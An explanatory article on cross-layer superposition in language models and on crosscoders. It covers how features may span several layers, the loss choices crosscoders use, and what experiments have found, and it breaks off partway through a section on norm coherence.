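# Cross-layer superposition and crosscoders: features that span many layers of a language model

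## How a feature can be spread over several layers

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a passage of text. Its developers train it on examples instead of programming it line by line, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers inside it stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They look for *features*, properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about Copenhagen", and they have mostly looked in one layer at a time. That approach may sometimes fail because of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute a feature jointly and no single layer contains it. Anthropic's interpretability team raised the problem under that name in January 2024. That October, it proposed *crosscoders*, which learn one dictionary of features for many layers at once.

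### Residual streams, neurons and superposition

Almost every current language model is a transformer. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called the residual stream, and its layers work on that list in turn. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on one token at a time. Each part computes something from the current stream and adds the result back in. Leaving attention aside, layer $l$ does this:

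$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x_l)$$

Whatever layer 3 adds is therefore still in the sum at layer 40 unless something in between cancels it. (A feature that one layer computes and the stream then carries along is a *persistent* feature, which is a different thing from a feature that several layers build together.)

The MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applying a nonlinear function, in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). So the output of the MLP is a sum over its neurons, $\sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is its fixed vector.

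By 2023 most of the field had given up on treating each neuron as one feature, and Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in very small networks, including one trained to compute absolute values. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so six neurons can handle only three features without superposition. But when the features were sparse enough, meaning that each was rarely present, the trained network represented more features than it had neurons.

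Sparsity makes superposition practical. Suppose a network stores two features in a single number, as $f_1 - f_2$. If the two rarely occur together, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, reading the first from positive values and the second from negative ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two features in one dimension, the ReLU decoder's share of explained variance approaches 1 as the features become sparser, while the best linear decoder's share stays at one half. When both features are present, they partly cancel, and this interference makes the readout wrong.

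Storing features in this way is different from computing them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls the first representational superposition, in which the residual stream holds compressed copies of features the model has already computed. In computational superposition, the harder case, the model has more features to compute than neurons to compute them with, so each neuron must help compute many features. Cross-layer superposition, as the term is used here, concerns the neurons, and occurs when those that jointly represent a feature are in different layers.

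The standard tool for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations at one place in the model. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

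Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty pushes most entries of $f$ to zero, so on any input a handful of active entries must account for the whole vector. Each entry is called a *latent*, and researchers hope that each latent matches one feature, though nothing guarantees it. They usually also fix the length of the decoder vectors. Otherwise training could shrink the $f_i$ and lengthen the vectors to compensate, and the penalty would have no effect.

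SAEs made superposition a less pressing problem. In the July 2024 instalment of Anthropic's informal research bulletin, *Circuits Updates* (2024), co-founder Chris Olah wrote that superposition would have headed the field's list of problems a year earlier, but that progress since then had been very significant. Anthropic had by then trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features. Olah thought many more remained, because the SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also provide information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. This suggested at least a hundred times as many features again. The missing features are rare ones, and a larger dictionary might capture more of them. However, a larger dictionary does not help when the chosen layer holds only part of a feature.

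### A neuron that made sense only in company

The first published hint of cross-layer superposition came from Anthropic research into whether penalising a model's activity during training could give it cleaner neurons. The researchers were collecting counterexamples, and in the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Olah described one from a one-layer model. A very sparsely active neuron responded mainly to three kinds of text: "'s" after "it", a slash after "and", and "of" after "many" or "some". No other neuron fired to tell the three apart. The model still made sensible and different predictions in each case, because its output depended on the neuron together with the residual stream, neither of which was enough alone.

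Chen and Olah then cut the stream so that the final prediction depended only on the MLP's output, but the mixing remained. One neuron now fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model predicted words like "was" or "had" when the neuron fired weakly, and "acy" when it fired strongly. Removing one way of combining signals had produced another, which they considered even harder to work with.

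Anthropic remarked in the bulletin that the first neuron might be a case of a more general issue, "cross-layer superposition", which it expected to discuss later. The bulletin also listed building a toy language model that exhibits it as an open problem. Anthropic asked readers to treat all this like remarks at a lab meeting. The example is also limited because it involves only one MLP and the residual stream around it. It shows a neuron whose meaning depends on what lies outside its layer, but not two MLPs jointly computing one feature.

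### Why neighbouring layers may act as one

Olah's July 2024 note "The Next Five Hurdles" argues from the transformer's architecture that we should expect features to be spread over several layers. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. A large model has many layers, say 100.
2. Its circuits are much shorter than that. If a step is something that has to wait for the result of the step before, a typical circuit has fewer than ten.
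3. Most layers therefore cannot be a step of their own. A step has ten or more layers in which to happen, and most neighbouring layers do not depend on each other's output.
4. Two layers that do not depend on each other, and that take their input from the same stream and add to it, are equivalent to one layer containing the neurons of both.
5. Within one layer, networks represent features by combinations of neurons.
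6. So one should expect combinations that straddle the boundary between layers.

The claim about equivalence is simple algebra. After layers 10 and 11 the stream contains

$$x + \mathrm{MLP}_{10}(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_{11}\big(x + \mathrm{MLP}_{10}(x)\big)$$

If layer 11 is insensitive to what layer 10 added, the last term is $\mathrm{MLP}_{11}(x)$. Each MLP is a sum over neurons, so the two together are one longer sum, and the order of the layers no longer matters. Training adjusts the neurons to reduce prediction error, and since the boundary between the layers makes no difference to the output, training doesn't favor keeping a feature's neurons in one layer.

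The claim about depth is the part of the argument most open to challenge. It is an empirical claim, and Olah offered the hurdles as a personal perspective. It is also a claim about averages. Layers 10 and 11 may be parallel for nearly every circuit that passes through them but strictly sequential for one, where layer 11 turns an intermediate feature from layer 10 into a different feature. That one is a multi-step circuit and needs a different treatment, so the conclusion should be only that the layers are "almost parallel". The argument also shows only that nothing prevents features from combining across layers, and doesn't establish that this happens in trained models.

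For example, suppose A, B and C are three unrelated features. A neuron in layer 10 fires for A or B, and a neuron in layer 11 fires for A or C.

| Present in the input | Layer 10 neuron | Layer 11 neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A later neuron can detect A by adding the two activations and applying a threshold between 1 and 2. B and C can also be recovered, because the layer 10 activation minus the layer 11 activation is positive only for B, and the reverse difference is positive only for C. The two neurons together represent three features, although neither represents any one of them on its own.

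The last row of the table shows the interference. If B and C occur together without A, the sum is again 2 and the later neuron fires wrongly. These errors are tolerable when the features are rare enough. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a thousand, B and C coincide on about one in a million, so there is roughly one false alarm for every thousand genuine cases of A.

An SAE trained on the neurons of layer 10 cannot separate A from B, however large its dictionary, because its input is identical for both. It will produce a latent for "A or B", which a researcher will probably label polysemantic or uninterpretable. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 11 does better, because both neurons have added their vectors by then. Reading the stream late enough is therefore one solution, but the right point differs from feature to feature, and between layers 10 and 11 the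 stream holds only part of A.

### Scattering one computation over every MLP

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has described a network in which this partial state lasts through nearly all of the layers. The design starts from a known single-layer construction, the "universal AND". The input is $d$ yes-or-no features, only a few of which are on at once. The task is to compute the AND of every pair, about $d^2/2$ results, with only $d$ neurons.

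The trick is to use several neurons to compute the AND of each pair of inputs. With $d = 1000$ inputs, there are 499,500 pairs. Each neuron is connected to a random hundred of the inputs and fires only when at least two of them are on. We can learn very little from a single neuron, because any of 4,950 different pairs could have made it fire. But about ten neurons are connected to both inputs in any particular pair. All ten fire when both inputs are on, but most of them don't when only one is. The average over the ten is therefore a good estimate of the AND, provided that few inputs are on in total.

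Bushnaq's version divides the residual stream into two separate subspaces, one for the inputs and one for the results, and assigns each neuron to an MLP at random. No MLP writes to the input subspace, so the neurons cannot affect one another, and the network computes exactly what it would with all of them in one wide layer. But each AND is now spread over many layers. The ten neurons that serve a given pair may sit in layers 4, 9, 17 and so on up to 60. Finding out at layer 30 whether the pair is on would require combining neurons from many MLPs, several of which have not run yet. Bushnaq expects an SAE on the stream anywhere before the last MLP to return mostly half-computed values that correspond to nothing recognisable. That seems right for the early layers, where each partial sum is still compatible with many pairs. It is less obvious near the end, when nine of the ten neurons have already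 contributed.

This hand-designed network shows that cross-layer superposition is possible in the strict sense. In a real model, the most convincing evidence for Bushnaq would be a circuit whose variables or operations nobody can localise to any single MLP.

Behind the example is a broader view, in which the natural units of a network are not features at all. They are small subnetworks, many more than could each have neurons of their own, which a large network runs in superposition on the condition that only a few are active on any input. A single neuron of a small subnetwork may correspond to neurons scattered over a range of layers in the large one. Bushnaq's first error estimates for networks of several layers were wrong, and a corrected version, written with Linda Linsefors, puts the number of subnetworks that fit at roughly

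$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms, where $D$ is the width of the large network, $d$ now stands for the width of each subnetwork, and $z$ is the number active at once. With $D = 4096$, $d = 8$ and $z = 4$ that comes to about 16,000, against 512 if each had its own neurons. The main source of error is activity that leaks from active subnetworks into idle ones and returns as noise one layer later. It first appears in the second layer, so a toy model with one hidden layer never has to deal with it.

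### The toy model that nobody has built

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the toy language model that Anthropic asked for in January 2024. The nearest thing is a trained network that does not process language. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. One test case was a "toy model of cross-layer distributed representations", in which a single function can span several layers. The method recovered a component for each function, including those that spanned layers, with a small error.

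It is unclear whether that network is in superposition. It extends a simpler network with a single hidden layer, which seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the apparent gain to a side effect of the residual connection, which mixed the inputs into the training targets. Removing the mixing eliminated the gain. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) fixes the single-layer case by dropping the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With the squared error, the network computes half of the functions and ignores the rest. The fourth power penalizes large individual errors much more heavily, so the network spreads its neurons over all the functions. No one seems to have extended this fix to several layers,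 where the leaking noise would begin to matter.

Anthropic has published a very small language model, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* to study which weights are by-products of superposition. The model has only one layer, so it has no second MLP over which a feature could spread. Shi and colleagues distinguish features that persist from features that layers form jointly. They found no published bound on how many jointly formed features a network could hold.

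### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts at all?

The argument from parallel layers assumes that networks mix features within a layer, which several researchers disputed during 2026. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis. It counts each neuron as two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. The essay also retracts a well-known example. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah had found an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing downstream uses that combination. Checking for downstream use is also a useful test for cross-layer features.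 In the A, B, C example, the sum of the two neurons represents A for the network only if some later neuron depends on that sum.

A month later Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have a single or dominant role, though some are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to a question about password cracking, for the tool John the Ripper, and to one about the Gospels, for the evangelist. Judged only by what makes it fire, this neuron would look polysemantic. Across their sample, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

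This does count against the A, B, C picture. The layer 10 neuron adds the same fixed vector whether A or B activates it, so if A and B are unrelated, that vector should reflect both, but Shone and Dunlap rarely found such neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar view on theoretical grounds. She thinks there is probably something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but that interference would be too harmful in the neurons. If that is right, cross-layer superposition in the strict sense is rare because superposition among neurons is rare.

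A feature can span several layers even if no neuron has a second, unrelated job, because a network can divide the work on one feature among many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easy for contributions from different depths to add up. Larger models also seem to use more neurons for each prediction. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An SAE confined to one layer would find only part of a feature spread over several layers, although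 each part might be readable by itself.

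## Why separate dictionaries repeat features, and how a crosscoder merges them

Persistent features also appear at many layers, because one layer computes them and the residual stream carries them forward. Such a feature is complete at every layer it passes through, so an SAE trained at any of those layers can find all of it. But each SAE will find it separately, so researchers who train one SAE per layer end up with many latents for the same feature.

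### Thirteen latents for three features

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked SAE latents in adjacent layers by how closely their activity correlated, and fairly often found that a latent had a duplicate one layer up. Other latents had no counterpart in the layer before, and some of these looked like ANDs or ORs of earlier features. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) followed individual latents through GPT-2 Large. One that responds to positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into content and attribution, and one for local syntax gradually faded.

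Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, use a hypothetical circuit to show what the copies cost. Suppose it runs from layer 10 to layer 14. Features 1 and 2 are already in the stream at layer 10. The MLPs of layers 12 and 13 combine them, say with an AND, into feature 3, and all three features are still there at layer 14. Separate SAEs learn features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times:

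$$2 \times 5 + 1 \times 3 = 13$$

A diagram of the circuit then needs an arrow from each latent to its copy one layer later, which makes four arrows for feature 1, four for feature 2 and two for feature 3. The AND adds two arrows at each of the two layers that compute it. So only four of the fourteen arrows represent computation, and the other ten show features persisting from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents and two arrows.

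If SAEs find the same feature at forty layers, a single layer may have written it and the other 39 may have left it unchanged, so duplication alone doesn't show cross-layer superposition. Superposition across layers would instead produce a feature that the SAEs at some layers find only in part. Both can happen to one feature. In the example above, the MLPs of layers 12 and 13 may each contribute part of feature 3, which then persists through later layers.

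Researchers can also try to merge the copies after training. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs up the latents of SAEs at different layers of Gemma 2 by comparing their weights. From the tenth layer on, the paired latents could replace a skipped layer with little loss of performance. But the method matches latents one to one, and some have no single counterpart. When McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) tried to start a multi-layer dictionary in *Gemma Scope 2* by joining SAEs from separate layers, they kept picking latents for the same concept. They solved this by working upwards from the earliest layer and, for each latent they chose, removing its closest match at each later layer from the candidates.

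SAE training is also partly random, which is a more basic difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their latents. Two SAEs at neighbouring layers may therefore divide up the same information differently even if nothing in the stream has changed. A crosscoder learns the latents for all layers together, so they don't have to be matched across layers afterwards.

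### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Let $x_l$ be the residual stream at layer $l$ for one token, and let $S$ be the set of layers that the crosscoder covers. The encoder turns all of these vectors into a single list of latent activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l \in S} W^l_{\text{enc}}\, x_l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

Each layer has its own encoder matrix $W^l_{\text{enc}}$, with one row per latent. Row $i$ determines how much the activity at layer $l$ counts for or against latent $i$. The encoder sums these contributions across all layers, adds a bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ that sets each latent's threshold, and applies the ReLU.

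The decoders then rebuild every layer from that one list:

$$\hat{x}_l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_l$ is the reconstruction of $x_l$, and $b^l_{\text{dec}}$ is a bias for that layer. Column $i$ of $W^l_{\text{dec}}$, written $d^l_i$ below, is the vector that latent $i$ contributes at layer $l$ when its activation is 1. Researchers use the length of this vector, $\lVert d^l_i \rVert$, called the latent's decoder norm, to measure how strongly the latent is present at that layer.

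The A, B, C example from the previous section shows what summing over layers can achieve. A crosscoder can cover places other than the residual stream; the one in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), for instance, spans 17 points before and after the attention and MLP parts of a small story-writing model. So let it read the two neurons directly, with activations $a_{10}$ (on for A or B) and $a_{11}$ (on for A or C). Three latents are enough:

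$$f_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{10} + a_{11} - 1), \quad f_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{10} - a_{11}), \quad f_C = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{11} - a_{10})$$

If only one of the features is present, only its own latent fires. A's decoder vectors have length 1 at both layers, while B's latent writes only to layer 10 and C's only to layer 11. Together, the three latents reconstruct both neurons exactly. Interference remains because A's latent fires when B and C occur together.

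Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\sum_{l \in S} \lVert x_l - \hat{x}_l \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{l \in S} \lVert d^l_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Unlike an SAE's decoder vectors, which usually have a fixed length, a crosscoder's must vary in length because a feature may be strong at one layer and absent at another. The penalty therefore multiplies each activation by its decoder norms, so that training cannot lower the penalty by, for example, halving $f_i$ and doubling all its decoder vectors.

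The layers also need to be on a common scale. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the average length of the residual stream vector grows from layer to layer, so the later layers would dominate the error without a correction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalise each layer's activations before training.

A crosscoder reduces the number of latents but not the number of weights. Each latent still has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer, so a crosscoder over 18 layers has about as many weights as 18 SAEs that each have as many latents as the crosscoder.

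### Adding the decoder norms or joining them

The penalty adds up a latent's decoder norms, which is not the only option. Take a latent with an activation of 1 and a decoder norm of 1 at each of four layers. One could instead join its four decoder vectors end to end and measure the length of the result:

$$\text{sum of norms: } 1+1+1+1 = 4 \qquad\quad \text{joined norm: } \sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = 2$$

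Four separate SAE latents, one per layer, would also add a total of 4 to the sparsity penalty. The sum of norms therefore makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of a set of SAEs, which is one reason Lindsey and colleagues used it in all their experiments. The joined norm would reduce the crosscoder's penalty just because its latents are spread across layers, and the reduction grows with the number of layers. With equal strength at 18 layers, the latent would add about 4.2 to the penalty instead of 18.

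The other reason is that the sum favors latents specific to one layer. Suppose a latent has norm 1 at one layer, and training could improve the reconstruction slightly by giving it a norm of 0.1 at a second. That raises the sum by 0.1 but the joined norm by only about 0.005, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$. The sum therefore pushes such small norms to zero, whereas the joined norm lets a latent keep them at many layers. Lindsey and colleagues think the joined norm may be preferable when neither layer-specific latents nor comparison with SAEs matters, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents.

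The sum of norms gives no direct reward for merging latents. If four single-layer latents with the same activation and the same vectors replace a latent that spans four layers, both terms of the loss stay the same. In the A, B, C example, two latents that copy the two neurons reconstruct everything perfectly. Their penalty is 2 when A is present and 1 when B or C is, the same as for $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_C$. Under the joined norm, the penalty for $f_A$ is only about 1.4, so the more informative dictionary, $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_C$, has the lower loss.

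Training with the sum merges copies because latents are scarce. The same algebra applies if the index $l$ runs over models instead of layers, so a crosscoder can also compare two models, such as one before and after fine-tuning. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, works through that case. A latent shared by two layers or models incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in both, so if it lowers the loss at all, it lowers it by twice as much as a latent that serves only one. When there are too few latents to represent every feature separately, training therefore favors the shared ones.

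Their experiments with synthetic data fit this account. With 4,096 latents available for 450 true features, shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents were active more often, apparently because each had to cover more than one feature to be worth using. Latents are normally scarce when a crosscoder is trained on a large language model. This scarcity explains why the crosscoder merges the copies of a persistent feature, since merging saves latents. Scarcity is less helpful for resolving cross-layer superposition in the A, B, C example, because copying the neurons takes two latents and separating the features takes three.

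Many later crosscoders drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) uses BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, in this case an average of 64 per token. Training then minimises only the reconstruction error. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for a dictionary shared by several models, partly because the older penalty can create latents that falsely look specific to one model. Ranking latents by strength can still require a choice about how to combine the norms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) ranks the latents of a cross-layer transcoder by activation times joined norm, and describes this as common practice.

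### What counts as the same feature

Merging copies requires a criterion for when two occurrences are the same feature. The earliest approach treated occurrences as the same feature if they shared a direction. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary to the vectors from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. Each entry is a single vector shared by all layers, and only its activation can change between layers. They found that these activations rose and fell smoothly with depth, and that entries that were strong in the early layers gradually weakened in later ones.

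One dictionary entry represented the verb "left", as in "he left the house", in later layers. At layer 0, it activated just as strongly for "left hand" and "left wing". By layer 4, its activation alone identified the verb about as accurately as a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. An entry's meaning can therefore change from one layer to another even though its direction is fixed.

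Each crosscoder latent has one activation per token, shared across all layers, but its decoder vectors can point in different directions at different layers. The crosscoder therefore treats directions at different layers as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs.

The better criterion depends on whether models keep a feature in the same direction across layers. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the vectors from every layer of several models, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. On any given token, latents were often active at only one layer, though the researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Features changing direction between layers could explain this, because a latent tied to one direction stops detecting a feature once the feature's direction changes. But they also tried to correct for such changes with a learned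 transformation for each layer, and the result stayed much the same, so changing directions may not be the whole explanation.

Lawson and colleagues' finding is also in some tension with the matching studies. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work as showing that most features in the residual stream change relatively little across layers. But the two methods measure different things. Matching can pair latents by their weights without running the model on any text, while Lawson and colleagues recorded which latents were active on each token.

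Matching features across layers by their activity also has weaknesses. A crosscoder latent's decoder norms are fixed, so if its norm is twice as large at layer 12 as at layer 6, its contribution is twice as large there on every token. Lawson and colleagues found that the layer at which a latent is active can differ from token to token, and a single crosscoder latent cannot represent that.

Demou and colleagues point out another problem. The loss scores each layer separately, so it does not require a latent's vectors at two layers to represent the same feature. One latent can fit two different features that always occur together as well as it fits a single feature. If an early layer detects the word "Copenhagen" and a later one represents "the capital of Denmark", one latent could cover both, although the model may have had to look up the second from the first.

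### What each variant reads and writes

The crosscoder described so far is *acausal*. It uses late layers to help reconstruct early ones, although layer 3 of the model cannot depend on layer 40. An acausal latent can therefore show which layers contain a feature, but not where the model computed it. In a *weakly causal* crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones. This kind could produce the simple diagram with three latents and two arrows, because each latent has a definite starting layer. McDougall and colleagues trained weakly causal crosscoders on four layers of each of five Gemma 3 models, at depths from 25% to 85% of the way through the model.

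A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents describe the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE rebuilds its own input and so describes what the model represents at one point.

| Dictionary | Each latent reads | Each latent writes to |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | activations at one place | the same activations |
| Per-layer transcoder | the input of one MLP | the output of that MLP |
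| Acausal crosscoder | the residual stream at every layer covered | the residual stream at the same layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | the residual stream at one layer | the residual stream at that layer and later ones covered |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

The weakly causal design suits persistent features better than jointly formed ones. In the A, B, C example, a latent has to read the stream after layer 11 to separate A from B, just as an SAE does. It therefore starts at layer 11 and leaves out the part of A that layer 10 contributed.

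## What crosscoders have found, and whether their latents span layers

The first published crosscoder experiment used the acausal design, in which every latent can read and reconstruct every layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model. They also trained a separate SAE at each layer with the same sparsity penalty. They described the results as preliminary.

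### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Whether a crosscoder or a set of SAEs does better depends on whether the comparison holds training computation or the total number of latents equal. Training a crosscoder with 100,000 latents takes about as much computation as training 18 SAEs with 100,000 latents each. Training 18 SAEs with 100,000 latents in total would take an eighteenth of that.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss than the SAEs. But the SAEs did better for the same amount of compute, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much to reach the same loss. Because the loss doesn't directly reward merging copies of a feature, Lindsey and colleagues also counted the latents active at once across the whole model, summing over the 18 SAEs. The crosscoder needed far fewer active latents for the same reconstruction error.

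The lower loss at equal size shows that the layers hold a lot of redundant information, but persistent features alone could produce that redundancy. The count of active latents is also an imperfect measure, because merging different features that occur together lowers it too. Lindsey and colleagues judged interpretability only informally. Crosscoder latents seemed to them about as interpretable as SAE latents, and the latents strongest at a particular layer seemed to resemble those of an SAE trained on that layer.

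They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, and grouped the latents by the layers and models in which they were strong. One group covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the later layers. The middle layers had two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models, which suggests that larger models develop new kinds of representation there.

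### Latents that build up, fade and change direction

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents from the 18-layer crosscoder to see how widely latents spread across layers. Most latents' norms peaked at one layer and were lower before and after it. Some fell suddenly, as they would for a feature confined to a few layers, but more often the change was gradual. Many latents had a substantial norm at most or even all layers.

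Decoder norms should rise gradually if several layers each contribute part of a feature. But Lindsey and colleagues caution that the norms could look the same if one layer produced the whole feature and the next amplified it. They thought circuit analysis would be the best way to distinguish the two cases. For example, one could delete layer 10's contribution while the model runs and check whether layer 11 still makes its own. If it does, the two layers were working in parallel; otherwise, layer 11 was responding to layer 10.

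Rescaling may be a simpler explanation for some of the gradual fading after the peak. The crosscoder received each layer's activations rescaled to a common size, so a vector that layer 5 writes and no later layer changes would look half as long once the residual stream has doubled in length. If the plotted norms are in rescaled units, even a feature that persists unchanged would appear to fade. Rescaling can't explain the gradual rise, because it would make the norms shrink from layer to layer.

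For most latents, the decoder vectors also changed direction substantially across layers, even where their norm stayed high, though they remained much more similar from layer to layer than chance would produce. Some latents kept a stable direction wherever they were strong, while at least one was present throughout the model but changed direction rapidly. A feature that the residual stream merely carried forward would keep its direction, because layers only add to the stream. The drift therefore suggests that later layers add something when the feature is present, or that the latent covers several features that occur together.

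Another of their experiments suggests where the drift comes from. The crosscoder read the stream just before one MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. Those found only in the output seemed to be newly computed. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its main inputs were latents for the individual words. Latents found in both had only weakly similar directions before the MLP and in its output. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features without changing them nonlinearly, but write them in a new direction.

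### Narrower windows and single-layer encoders

Training a crosscoder takes less computation if each latent covers only a few neighbouring layers, and this restriction might do little harm if most features are concentrated in a few layers. Lindsey and colleagues gave each latent a window of $K$ neighbouring layers and varied $K from 1, which amounts to training separate SAEs, to all 18. The loss fell roughly linearly as the window widened, so no width stood out as the best compromise. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full-width one that took the same computation to train. These results are consistent with the decoder norms, which show a mixture of narrow and broad latents.

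Lindsey and colleagues also tried weakly causal crosscoders, whose latents each read a single layer. For a given amount of computation, these did slightly better than the acausal crosscoder and slightly worse than the SAEs. But the weakly causal crosscoders needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the acausal version. Persistent features may account for some of that gap. If a feature first appears at layer 4 on some inputs and at layer 9 on others, a weakly causal crosscoder may need two latents for it. The team still found this design promising for tracing circuits, and thought that more efficient code might let it train with less computation than SAEs.

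### One SAE trained on every layer

Lawson and colleagues could measure how far a latent spreads across layers on a single token, because each latent of their multi-layer SAE has a separate activation at every layer. They first tried something close to a crosscoder, joining the vectors from all layers into one long input, but abandoned it because it couldn't show at which layers a latent was active. They also doubted that one set of latents should describe both early and late layers, because attention brings in information from other tokens between them.

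One measure of a latent's spread is the variance of the layer numbers at which it is active. A latent that is active only at layer 5 on one token and only at layer 9 on another has no variance on either token, but a variance of 4 over the two together. Over ten million tokens, the variance for a single latent was 54–88% as large as the variance for all latents pooled, depending on the model, so most latents were active at a wide range of layers. But only about 1–10% of a latent's variance occurred within single tokens, and the rest came from the latent being active at different layers on different tokens.

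This could also explain the gradual rises in Lindsey and colleagues' plots. A crosscoder's decoder norms are the same for every token, so if a feature appears abruptly but at different layers on different tokens, the crosscoder may learn a broad, smooth profile for it.

The single-token result may also make features look more local than they are. The SAE kept only the 32 strongest latents for each vector, so a latent counts as inactive at any layer where 32 others are stronger. A feature that changes direction across layers may also be represented by different latents at different layers. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs of latents with similar decoder vectors, but that check would miss cases where the latents point in very different directions. When they used learned transformations to make the layers more alike, the spread on a single token grew somewhat relative to the total, and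 the spread over many tokens fell to around 40% of the pooled variance.

### Writing to eight layers and reading two

Decoder norms show where a latent writes. Demou and colleagues asked in May 2026 where crosscoder latents get their information from. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight neighbouring layers in the middle of four models, and compared two measures. *Norm coherence* uses the decoder norms:

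$$c^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{\sum_l \lVert d^l_i \rVert}{\max_l \lVert d^l_i \rVert}$$

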